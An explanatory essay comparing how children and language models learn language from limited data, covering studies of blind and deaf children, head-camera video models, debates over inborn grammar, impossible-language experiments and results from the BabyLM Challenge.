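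Blind children even learn words for seeing. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a girl who had been blind since shortly after birth. By the age of three, she used "look" and "see" sensibly. When a researcher told sighted children wearing blindfolds to look up, they tipped their heads back, but Kelli kept her head still and raised her hands. She also distinguished looking from touching. When a researcher said she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it. When then told to look, she explored it with her hands. For Kelli, "look" meant examining something with her hands, her main way of learning about objects.

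Adults who were born blind know more than that. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked blind and sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning, including verbs of sight, such as "peek" and "stare", and of light, such as "glow" and "sparkle". The two groups gave very similar answers. The blind adults had learned, without seeing any of these things, that a peek is shorter than a stare and that a sparkle flickers while a glow is steady.

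Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to sort animals by appearance. Blind and sighted people largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people often infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a polar bear is a mammal can infer that it has fur, but not that it is white.

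Evidence from blind children may not show how a person would learn from words alone, because their other senses could be making up for the lack of sight. Blind children still touch things, move around, hear where sounds come from, and spend years with people who respond to what they do. A blind child who hears the word "cup" is often holding one, and can turn it over, drop it or ask for another, none of which a model can do when reading a fixed text.

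The objection is good, but accepting it means giving up the argument that LeCun's figures were meant to support. If 1% of the sensory data is nearly as useful as all of it, terabytes are a poor measure of what the senses contribute. A machine might also manage with a small amount of the right kind of experience.

### Children who cannot hear

Deafness provides a test in the other direction. A deaf child gets full visual input, along with touch, movement and the company of other people, but may lack language. Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn sign language on roughly the same timetable as hearing children learn speech. But more than 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, most of whom don't know a sign language when the child is born, and some of these children have access to very little language until they start school.

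Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi (2002) studied adults who had started to learn American Sign Language at school age or in their teens. Those who had grown up hearing and speaking, and then lost their hearing, did well in sign language. Those who had been born deaf and had little language before learning to sign did badly, even after many years of signing. Similarly, deaf adults who had signed from infancy did about as well in English as hearing adults who had learned it as a second language, while deaf adults with no early language did much worse.

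Years of sight, touch and play evidently did not make up for the missing language. They also didn't prepare these children to learn language quickly later, whereas an early language of any kind did prepare other children to do so. The delay affects more than grammar. Deaf children who get access to sign language late are also slower to pass tests of understanding that another person can hold a false belief.

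The harm is avoidable. Naomi Caselli, Jennie Pyers and Amy Lieberman (2021) found that deaf children of hearing parents gained vocabulary at a normal rate if they began to see sign language by the time they were six months old, even though their parents were usually still learning it.

These studies involve both when children get language and how much they get. A brain that gets no language in its early years may lose some of its ability to learn one, which has no clear equivalent in a language model. The studies make it hard to argue that several hundred terabytes of vision can stand in for tens of millions of words, though they don't rule out that sensory experience helps once a child has language.

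### Children who can do neither

Deafblind people would be the strictest test, but there are few clear cases. Helen Keller, the best known, had 19 months of ordinary experience before she lost her sight and hearing. The linguist Carol Chomsky (1986) tested three deafblind adults who understood speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and feeling the movements of the lips, jaw and throat. Their English was excellent, though two of them had lost both senses before the age of two and had learned nearly all their English from the limited information that touch gave them.

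All three had also been able to see and hear for some months or years. People born deafblind often have a condition that also affects other parts of the body, sometimes including the brain, and many learn little formal language. We can't tell how much of that comes from missing sensory data, the condition itself, or a lack of people who could communicate with them by touch. Byrnes's remark that deafblind people are basically as capable as anyone else fits people who lost their sight and hearing after infancy much better than people born without them.

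### Models that watch through a child's eyes

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The model turns each video frame into a list of numbers and each utterance into another list. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike when they did not. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the model gradually links the word to the object.

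To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures, so guessing would score 25%. It scored about 62% on frames from the same child's videos and about 35% on new, clean photographs of objects. This showed that a simple method could learn some word meanings from a small sample of one child's life. But the vocabulary was tiny, and the score on new photographs was not far above chance.

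Much more video is now available from BabyView, a collection that families record with cameras on young children's heads. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of it. Every part of each model, including the part that processes images, learned from BabyView alone. The test covered nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions, using only words from the training data. One model scored 53.6% and the other 50.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

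The same two models scored 66.5% and 61.9% after training on a similar amount of captioned photographs. OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on hundreds of millions of web images, scored 78.8%. The two models could therefore learn from pictures and words, but they learned almost nothing from the ones a child saw and heard.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the loose connection between what people say and what the camera records. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may be talking about lunch while the child looks at a sock. To test this explanation, they gave a growing share of the photographs the wrong captions. The better model's score fell from 66.5% to 64.6% when half the captions were wrong, to 61.2% when three-quarters were wrong, and to chance when all of them were. So a model can learn despite a lot of mismatched speech. Even with three-quarters of its captions wrong, it did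 much better than it did on BabyView, which suggests that blurred frames, short utterances or an even lower rate of matches also contribute.

They also tested directly whether seeing helps with language. They measured how well each model's text component did on text-only tests of grammar and word meaning, before and after training it together with images from BabyView. Scores fell from 72.4% to 71.4% in one model and from 58.8% to 54.6% in the other. Entrants in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text, also had little success with images, and none beat the organisers' baseline models in the image-and-text track.

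In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a larger release of BabyView, with 2,441 hours of video in English from 48 children. To separate learning to see from learning what words refer to, they tried two kinds of vision component, one trained only on BabyView frames and the other on about 1.7 billion internet images. They kept each one fixed while the model learned words from the children's video. The test was like Vong's, with 60 common objects and four photographs to choose from.

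With the internet-trained component, the model chose the right photograph 81.6% of the time. With vision learned from the children's own video, it did far worse, but still clearly better than the 25% expected from guessing. The internet-trained component did better even on test pictures from the children's cameras, so its advantage wasn't just due to familiarity with tidy photographs.

The 81.6% result shows that children's everyday experience contains enough information to learn the names of common objects if the learner can already see well. It doesn't show that a machine can do this from a child's data alone, because the internet images outnumber the BabyView frames by about 175 to one. Frank and colleagues leave open how much of this visual ability children learn and how much they inherit.

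An AI rater found that only about a tenth of the video frames matched something in the accompanying speech, though a check against human raters suggests that the true figure is nearer 16%. When Frank and colleagues trained the model on the matching tenth alone, its score rose to 88.8%. When they removed only that tenth, the score fell sharply. Including the other nine-tenths of the data made the model worse at learning the names of objects. The model had no way to tell which remarks were about something in view, whereas children can follow a pointing finger or a parent's gaze, and those who are better at this tend to learn words faster.

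The model also improved differently from a child. Its 2,441 hours of training data are equivalent to about seven months of waking life. A one-year-old has had more than that but recognises few of the 60 objects by name. In the second year, children's learning curve becomes much steeper than the model's. Visual input did not produce the acceleration that Frank had earlier found in children but not in text-only models. On a harder vocabulary test designed for children aged 5 to 12, the model scored only 48%, partly because some of the words were missing from its training data.

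All of these tests involve naming things or matching sentences to pictures, which is a small part of knowing a language. The failures may also be due more to present methods than to the data. Lin and colleagues set up their test as a public challenge because they think better algorithms could learn much more from the same 863 hours.

LeCun's answer is to change how machines learn. AMI, the company he founded after leaving Meta, builds models that learn from video by predicting a simplified description of a scene instead of every pixel. An earlier such model from Meta, V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is over 60 times the 16,000 hours that LeCun estimates for a four-year-old. The gap is much smaller than it is for words, but the machine again has more data than the child, and LeCun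 says that no machine can yet do what a house cat can.

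## Is knowledge of language inborn, or can it be learned from the input?

Children may need fewer words than language models because they already know part of what they have to learn. Since the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued that children are born with constraints on the form a human grammar can take, which he called Universal Grammar. Linguists call this view nativism. The rival view, statistical learning, is that children work out a language by tracking patterns in what they hear, with abilities they also use outside language. Both sides accept that a child has a prior of some kind, since a cat in the same house hears the same speech and learns no grammar. They disagree about whether that prior is specific to language.

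### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky's best-known argument is that children learn rules for which they hear too little evidence. The standard example is how English forms questions. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front: "Is the man happy?" A child who hears many such pairs could settle on either of two rules:

- Word-order rule: move the first "is" in the sentence.
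- Phrase rule: move the "is" that belongs to the main clause.

The rules give the same result for short sentences but not for "The man who is tall is happy." The first "is" in that sentence belongs to "who is tall", so the word-order rule moves the wrong "is" to the front and produces "Is the man who tall is happy?" The phrase rule produces the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?" The word-order rule looks simpler, because a child can apply it without grouping the words into phrases.

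The argument then runs as follows:

1. Children come to use the phrase rule.
2. Nearly all the questions they hear fit both rules, and questions that would tell the rules apart are missing or very rare.
3. With so little evidence, a learner with no relevant constraint would sometimes adopt the word-order rule.
4. Children don't.
5. So children have a constraint that favours the phrase rule, and they did not get it from the input.

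This conclusion is weaker than nativism, because a general tendency to organise things into parts within parts could lead a child to the phrase rule just as well. People may use the same tendency when they plan a meal or look at a face, so nativists need a further argument to show that the constraint is specific to language.

Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama (1987) tested whether children avoid the word-order rule. They had 30 children aged three to five ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions, with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made plenty of mistakes, including "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", but none of them moved the wrong "is". But Ben Ambridge and colleagues (2008) heard a few such errors in similar experiments, so children almost always avoid the rule, with rare exceptions.

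### Are the missing sentences really missing?

Chomsky suggested that a person might go through much of life without hearing a question that distinguishes between the two rules. In 2002, Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz looked for such questions. They soon found examples in the *Wall Street Journal*, such as "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" They also found some in transcripts of adults talking to children, such as "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?"

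Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied the same year by counting the questions in the transcripts of a girl called Nina. Of the 20,651 questions adults asked, none was a yes-or-no question of the deciding kind, and 14 were "where's the crib" questions. Legate and Yang argued that this share, about 0.07%, is far too low for children to learn the rule from. They compared it with the roughly 1.2% of sentences that contain evidence for another piece of grammar, which children master at about the same age.

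But a tiny share of a child's input can still be a lot of sentences. Nina's 14 questions came from about 46,500 adult sentences, or one in 3,300. At five words a sentence, the average child in the Denver recordings hears about 2,500 adult sentences a day. That child would hear one of these questions every day or two, or about 800 by the age of three. So the evidence exists, and the question is whether a child could notice and use 800 sentences scattered among 2.7 million.

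### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold published a proof that many people have taken to show that learning a language requires inborn constraints. In his set-up, a language is a set of strings. A teacher presents strings from the language one at a time, in any order and with any repetition, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. The learner succeeds if it reaches a correct grammar and never changes its guess again.

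Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a family that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. To see why, take the infinite language A, AA, AAA and so on. The teacher repeats A until the learner guesses that A is the whole language. A learner that can handle every finite language must eventually make this guess. The teacher then adds AA, waits until the learner guesses that the language consists of A and AA, then adds AAA, and continues forever. Every string in the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner changes its guess infinitely many times and so never settles on the right answer.

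The standard mathematical families of grammars all include every finite language and some infinite ones, so a learner has to rule out some of these languages in advance. Gold's proof also depends on strict assumptions, namely that the learner never finds out that a string is wrong, must get the grammar exactly right, and faces a teacher who may choose examples to mislead it. Gold showed that learners can master much larger families if someone tells them which strings are not in the language. Parents seldom correct grammar consistently, but they don't try to mislead their children. If sentences turn up with stable probabilities, a learner can also draw conclusions from what it never hears. For example, someone who has heard A a million times and never AA has good reason to think AA is not allowed.

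Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi (2007) used this idea to prove that an ideal learner could learn any language a computer can generate. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that this learner makes calculations no computer can carry out. They add that, as far as they know, every method proven to learn all such languages needs unrealistic amounts of time and data. A learner with limited time and data has to restrict the grammars it considers.

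Kodner and colleagues take these results as firm support for Chomsky's argument. The results do show that a child needs a prior, but a general preference for simple explanations would count as one. Gold's theorem sets no limit on how long the learner can take, so it can't explain why a child needs fewer words than a machine.

### What a general learner can pick up

In 1996, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport showed that infants can find words in a stream of speech from statistics alone. They played 24 eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech, in which four invented words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", were repeated in random order in a flat voice without pauses. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same next syllable. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, each with a probability of 1/3. This difference in probability was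 the infants' only clue to where one word ended and the next began.

The infants then heard single items from a loudspeaker for as long as they kept looking towards it. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the invented words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in new orders. In a second experiment, 24 more infants heard words and sequences that straddled a boundary between two words, such as "kupado". They listened for 6.77 seconds to the words and 7.60 seconds to the straddling sequences. Infants often listen longer to what is less familiar, so two minutes had been enough for them to tell the words from the other sequences.

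Real speech is harder to divide into words. Yang (2004) applied a similar method to transcripts of speech to children, placing a word boundary wherever a syllable was unusually hard to predict from the one before. Only about 42% of the words the method picked out were real, and it found 23% of the real words, mainly because most words that parents say to young children have one syllable. When Yang added the assumption that every word has exactly one main stress, both figures rose above 70%. That assumption could be inborn, but children might also learn it.

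Grammar was the subject of a 2011 study by Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier. They wanted to know whether a learner with no built-in preference for phrases would choose a grammar that uses them. They took the speech that adults had addressed to a boy called Adam and replaced each word with its part of speech, which left about 2,300 different sentence patterns. They then scored several kinds of grammar by Bayes' rule:

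score = prior probability of the grammar × probability of the sentences given the grammar

Shorter grammars have a higher prior probability, and the sentences are more probable under a grammar that allows few others. A list of all the patterns fits perfectly but is very long, while a very short grammar allows almost any sentence. Grammars without phrases scored best on the most common patterns alone, but a grammar that builds phrases inside phrases scored best on the whole set. That grammar could also handle questions like "Is the man who is tall happy?", although Adam's data contained none.

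Robert Berwick, Chomsky and two colleagues replied that this doesn't explain how a learner discovers that the rule for questions depends on phrases. A learner can know that sentences contain phrases and still form questions by moving the first "is". The study by Perfors and colleagues weakens the case for an inborn *preference* for phrases, but they gave their learner the parts of speech and the ability to represent a grammar with phrases.

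### Language models as evidence

Language models seem to offer a more direct test, since their developers built in none of the rules that linguists thought necessary. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that their success refutes strong claims that language is innate. The models can fit a huge range of patterns, most of them unlike any human language, yet they learn grammar by predicting text. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn a sentence about an accordion "that is being repaired" and "is out in the rain" into a question, and it correctly moved the "is" from "is out in the rain" to the front.

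He grants that models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as children receive. But he expects models with small design changes to learn from human-sized datasets, and he points to evidence that a model already learns most features of syntax from 10 to 100 million words.

Kodner and colleagues reply that Chomsky set out to explain this same data gap. They also deny that the models are unconstrained. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained several kinds of neural network on examples that fitted both a rule based on word order and a rule based on phrases. Some designs, including the transformer used in today's language models, learned the phrase rule, while others learned the word-order rule. Each design evidently has a bias, even though nobody deliberately built one in.

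They are also sceptical of test scores from small models. In the subject-verb agreement part of the BLiMP grammar test, a model could get every answer right by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun. They also object that neural networks have not reproduced an imbalance in children's mistakes. Children learning English often treat irregular verbs as regular, as in "feeled", but make the opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", only about 0.2% of the time.

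The linguist Roni Katzir objected that models and children learn different things from similar amounts of data. English speakers accept "the woman that Ann met and that Bob wrote to" but not "the woman that Ann met and that Bob wrote a letter". In 2023, ChatGPT preferred the wrong sentence in a pair of this kind, and Katzir and colleagues had found the same error in four other models. Those models are now old, but Katzir had said in advance that his conclusion would not change if a later model succeeded with more training data.

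Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test of the standard example, training two kinds of network on 8.5 million words of speech to children. Both networks predicted ordinary sentences well, but the questions they formed fitted the word-order rule better than the phrase rule. Chomsky's argument predicts this mistake for a learner without the right constraint, though the result shows only that these two designs lack it.

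A model trained on trillions of words can't settle the dispute, because Chomsky's argument is about what a learner can do with a child's input. If questions that separate the rules were as common in the model's text as in Nina's transcripts, a corpus of 25 trillion words would contain several hundred million of them. It would also contain linguistics textbooks that give the example and its answer. Success after that much evidence shows that the rule can be learned from enough text, which few nativists would deny. A model that learned the rule from as many words as a child hears, with no bias specific to language, would be much stronger evidence. It would show that a child *could* learn the rule without inborn grammar, but not whether children actually do.

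### Impossible languages

If nativists are right that inborn constraints limit people to certain kinds of grammar, a machine without those constraints should just as easily learn kinds that no spoken language has. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that language models cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission*. They created a series of "impossible" languages by applying a fixed procedure to every sentence in the English text from the BabyLM Challenge. In some, they shuffled the tokens, either at random or in an order that depended on the length of the sentence. In others, they reversed all or part of the sentence, or moved verb endings four words later. They then trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, from scratch on each version.

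The measure of learning was perplexity, which restates loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Throughout training, GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on normal English and the highest on randomly shuffled English. Its perplexity was slightly higher on reversed sentences than on normal English, and only very slightly higher on sentences with delayed verb endings. GPT-2 did learn to expect the delayed endings in the right place, but more slowly and less reliably than endings that came straight after the verb.

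Kallini and colleagues trace this preference to *information locality*. In human languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together, and a model that predicts the next token also uses nearby clues most easily. This bias helps with language but isn't specific to it. The linguist Tim Hunter pointed out that the test of verb endings can't show that a model prefers rules based on phrases, because neither of the placements it compares, directly after the verb and four words later, depends on phrases.

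Later experiments gave mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the method to several languages and found that the models' biases only partly matched those of humans. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla trained GPT-2 on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and on altered versions of each. It usually learned the real and altered versions about equally well, and sometimes learned the altered version more easily. Perplexity differed much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions.

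One reason for the disagreement may be how each team split up the text. Kallini and colleagues' tokens could be parts of words, so a shuffle could separate the pieces of "bookshelf". Ziv and colleagues split the text at spaces, which would keep words whole and make their shuffled sentences less scrambled.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on some of the altered languages than on the matching normal text.

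| Change to the English text | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb ending four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on word order, so they can master any altered language whose meaning can still be recovered. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they may have learned to translate the altered sentences back into English rather than learned a strange language as a first language. Size alone also made little difference among the smaller Qwen models. From 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the increase for the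 every-second-token language fell only from 13% to 12%.

Both sides say these results support them. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the impossible languages models find hard to learn are random or complicated, and that models learn several others almost as easily as English. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares co-authors with the Kallini study, replies that models are evidence against the idea that the necessary biases must be absolute and specific to language, but don't rule out inborn biases.

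It is also unclear which languages are impossible for people, and it would be unethical to raise a child on a reversed language to find out. *Language Re-generation* (2026) notes that a study often cited as showing that people fail to learn "impossible" languages followed a single person. In an experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues (2003), adults learned "impossible" rules for Italian about as quickly and accurately as real ones, although their brains seemed to process the two differently.

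### Training a prior into a network

If children have a useful prior, researchers might be able to give one to a machine. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) gave a neural network a prior before training it on any English. They wrote a program that generates artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a rule such as "one or more copies of AB". The program produces simple rules more often than complicated ones.

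In each round of training, a copy of the network learned a new invented language from example strings, and the researchers measured its errors on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn better. After many rounds, these starting parameters allowed the network to learn simple languages quickly.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the trained network on 56 artificial languages it had not seen. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples to do as well. The trained network performed nearly as well as a Bayesian program designed for such languages, and it learned each one in at most two and a half minutes, while the program had taken up to seven days.

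The benefit mostly disappeared on English. After training on 8.5 million words of speech to children, the network with the prior had a perplexity of 19.67, compared with 19.75 for an ordinary one. The prior could help more with less data, as when a small network trained on about 270,000 words, a thirty-second of the corpus, had a perplexity of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The prior also helped with sentences that repeat a structure, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", which resemble the repeating patterns in the artificial languages. Without such sentences, the two networks scored almost the same on one of the grammar tests.

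In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) deny that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. A real prior would keep influencing the learner, but this network got worse at unseen strings if it was trained for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had allowed. It also failed to learn a rule that requires some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network could tell where a string should end only in strings with up to 38 As, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any number.

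Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that training on one well-chosen artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000. They think the network acquires useful tools, such as a way to count, rather than a general bias toward simplicity. The distinction matters little for saving data. The experiment shows that earlier training can cut the number of examples a network needs tenfold when the new task closely resembles the old ones, and that a prior made from artificial languages helps little with English.

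### One child's recordings

The First 1,000 Days team took the opposite approach and gave a program as little prior knowledge as possible. Raviv and colleagues trained a separate copy on the speech around each of eight children, in the order the child heard it. The program starts with random parameters. One part sorts the sound, in 20-millisecond steps, into 512 types of unit, and another learns to predict the next unit. Like Saffran's infants, the program can discover words only by learning which sounds reliably follow others.

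After 24 simulated months, the copy trained on data from a child the team calls Coral had units matching 38 of the 39 English phonemes, or basic speech sounds. It had also learned nearly all the 649 words on a standard checklist of early vocabulary. Across the eight children, the programs reached vocabulary milestones an average of 22 days earlier or later than the children did.

This match in timing is less impressive than it sounds, because the team tuned each program to its child. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the program updated its parameters, and the age at which the child knew half the words on the checklist to time a later stage of learning. The team counted a word as learned once the program had correctly predicted its sounds in 15 places. The programs did not learn what words meant, whereas parents reported which words their children understood.

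The program wasn't given the real recordings either. To avoid noise and echoes, the team used machine transcripts and had a text-to-speech program read them aloud in eight women's voices. The program being trained therefore never had to separate a voice from a running tap or follow two people talking at once. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes models trained without this help, on real home recordings in English and French. They did not become better at distinguishing the sounds of the language they were trained on, but a model trained on audiobooks did.

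The program learned only 80 of the 649 words when it was given 30% of Coral's daily speech. That 30% was about 2.6 hours a day, or roughly 9,000 words at the median rate for the eight homes. Hart and Risley estimated that children in families on welfare heard slightly fewer words a day than that, and all of those children learned to talk. The program also needed to go over each day's speech 25 to 30 times. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the way the brain replays memories during sleep, but nobody knows whether a child's brain replays speech that often.

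A general method can find speech sounds and word forms in one child's input if something else cleans up the audio first. The team has not yet tested grammar, where nativists make their strongest claims.

### Learning by taking part

Every learner described so far receives its data passively. In 2025, Caroline Rowland and colleagues proposed a framework in which children build their language through active and social learning. A baby who crawls to a cupboard and bangs a pan changes what the adults say next, and a toddler who points at a dog will probably hear the word "dog". The more children learn, the more they can get out of the next conversation.

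Choosing one's own data can make learning far more efficient. Suppose someone has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Ten well-chosen questions, such as "Is it above 500?", are enough. If someone else picks the cut-off points at random, it takes about 1,500 questions on average. Children can't choose what they hear this precisely, but the example shows how two learners with the same reasoning ability can need very different amounts of data.

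Experiments suggest that live interaction helps infants learn language. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) gave nine-month-old American infants 12 sessions with a Mandarin speaker who read and played with them. Afterwards, the infants could distinguish two Mandarin sounds that infants in an English-speaking comparison group could not. Infants who got the same material from video or audio recordings showed no measurable learning. Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade (2008) found that infants changed their babbling to resemble their mothers' speech when the mothers responded to it straight away, but not when the responses came at times unrelated to the babbling.

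Rowland and colleagues offer a framework for building theories but don't estimate how many fewer words children need to hear because of interaction. The reduction from conversation may be limited, since the children in Mexico and Papua New Guinea learn to talk on schedule even though people seldom speak to them directly.

### What each answer would mean for data needs

If nativists are right, a better general learning method won't be enough to match a child. Developers would also have to supply the missing constraints, either by writing them into the model or by training them in with other data. McCoy and Griffiths's network shows that the second option is possible, but also that the constraints need to suit the task. If children instead rely on a general learning method, developers could in principle copy it and use it for things besides language, though someone would first have to find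 out what it is. If children learn much of their language through interaction, a larger or cleaner corpus won't provide that, and a model would need to ask questions and get replies during training.

Even a complete inborn grammar would close very little of the data gap by itself. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that syntax is a tiny part of what a speaker knows about English. Evidence Piantadosi cites suggests that a model learns most of its syntax in the first 100 million words and spends the rest of its training on other things, such as knowledge of the world. Building in all of grammar would therefore save a leading model perhaps 100 million of its 25 trillion words of training data, unless the built-in grammar also helped it learn what words mean and how the world works.

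## What can a language model learn from a child's ration of words?

The evidence Piantadosi cites suggests that a model learns most of its syntax from its first 100 million words. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can do with no more than that. The limit is 100 million words in the main track, called Strict, and 10 million in Strict-Small.

The organisers based these limits on how many words children hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, which the organisers rounded up to 100 million. Ten million is roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

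The organisers also supply a corpus. They wanted its 100 million words to resemble what children hear, but researchers have transcribed far less speech to children than that. In 2023, such speech made up 5% of the corpus, film subtitles 31%, and Wikipedia, in ordinary and simplified English, 25%. The rest came from books, adult conversations and the subtitles of educational videos. By 2025, speech to children had risen to 29%, and children's stories made up another 26%.

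### How BLiMP tests grammar

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each set tests one point of English grammar. One pair is:

- Many girls insulted themselves.
- Many girls insulted herself.

The testing program calculates the probability the model gives to each whole sentence, and the model scores a point if the acceptable one is more probable. The model doesn't have to answer a question or explain anything. The two sentences are nearly identical, so most of what affects their probability, such as length and topic, cancels out. Other pairs test subject-verb agreement, for example, or where words like "ever" can appear.

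Guessing would score 50%. Individual people agree with the intended answers about 89% of the time, and the majority vote of a group agrees about 96% of the time. A model that scores in the high eighties is therefore about as accurate as one person, but less accurate than a majority vote.

### 2023: near-human grammar after hundreds of readings

Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel won both text tracks of the first round with a model called ELC-BERT. It is based on BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by predicting missing words in a passage from the words on both sides, whereas a chatbot's model uses only the words that come before.

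ELC-BERT also gives each layer a weighted mix of the outputs of all the earlier layers, whereas each layer in a standard design works on the output of the layer below it. The runner-up used the same underlying design, LTG-BERT, and did almost as well, so Warstadt and colleagues give LTG-BERT much of the credit.

The table compares ELC-BERT with the organisers' best simple model, or baseline, and with two models that had far more text.

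| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 | 74 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 | 60 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 | 66 |
| Best baseline | 10 million words | 63% | 62% | 0.10 | 50 |
| RoBERTa | 30 billion tokens | 87% | 79% | 0.24 | 70 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 | 71 |

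GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. MSGS tests which of two rules a model learns when its training examples fit both, much as in Chomsky's argument about questions. In one version, every training sentence with an adjective also contains the word "the", so the model could learn to detect either. Each test sentence has only one of the two, as in "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". A model scores 1 if it always follows the grammatical rule (detecting the adjective) and −1 if it always follows the superficial one (detecting "the").

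ELC-BERT's overall score beat that of Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters that was trained on about 15,000 times as much text. But its lead came entirely from MSGS. On BLiMP and GLUE alone, with the organisers' weighting, Llama 2 would have scored slightly higher. The GLUE comparison was also uneven, because the small models had extra training on each task, while Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt. The organisers also removed any test question with a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus, so the small models were not tested on words missing from their training text.

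The BLiMP result has only one of these problems, the filtering. ELC-BERT, trained on 100 million words, scored within about four points of an individual person on this test, and Llama 2 did no better with 2 trillion tokens. But ELC-BERT went through the 100-million-word corpus more than 450 times, and the smaller one more than 2,000 times.

The most popular idea that year was curriculum learning, giving a model easy material first and harder material later. Thirteen of the 31 teams tried it. They ranked sentences by length, by how common the words were, by grammatical complexity or by how hard they were for another model to predict. Some began with a small vocabulary and enlarged it. Most attempts brought no consistent improvement. Richard Diehl Martinez and colleagues won a prize for the most thorough test. They compared several kinds of curriculum with ordinary training and found few benefits.

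Teams in a third track could add any amount of material other than language, such as music or pictures, to their 100 million words. On average, they did worse than teams with only 10 million words of text. The track's winner succeeded by joining passages from the corpus in 40 different combinations, which worked better than training on the original text 40 times.

### 2024: two ways of predicting at once

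Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns both to fill in blanks and to predict the next word. A blank-filling model normally predicts a missing word at that word's own position, while a next-word model predicts it one position earlier. GPT-BERT makes both kinds of prediction one position early, so a single network can be trained on both tasks.

With 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP, compared with 73.1% for BabyLlama, the better of the two text baselines on that test. With 10 million words, GPT-BERT scored 81.2%. The winning score in each track was only about a point higher than in 2023, and there was little room left for improvement.

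A new test called EWoK showed that the models still lacked much basic knowledge of the world. It again uses pairs of descriptions, one true and one false, and a model has to assign the true one a higher probability. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and Ali turns left, the piano is now on Ali's right, not the left. The best score in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) was 58.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 95% for people.

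In 2024, teams that used more computation generally scored better, partly because they could go through the corpus more times. This made it hard to tell whether a winning team had found a better training method or had just trained for longer.

### 2025: a limit on rereading

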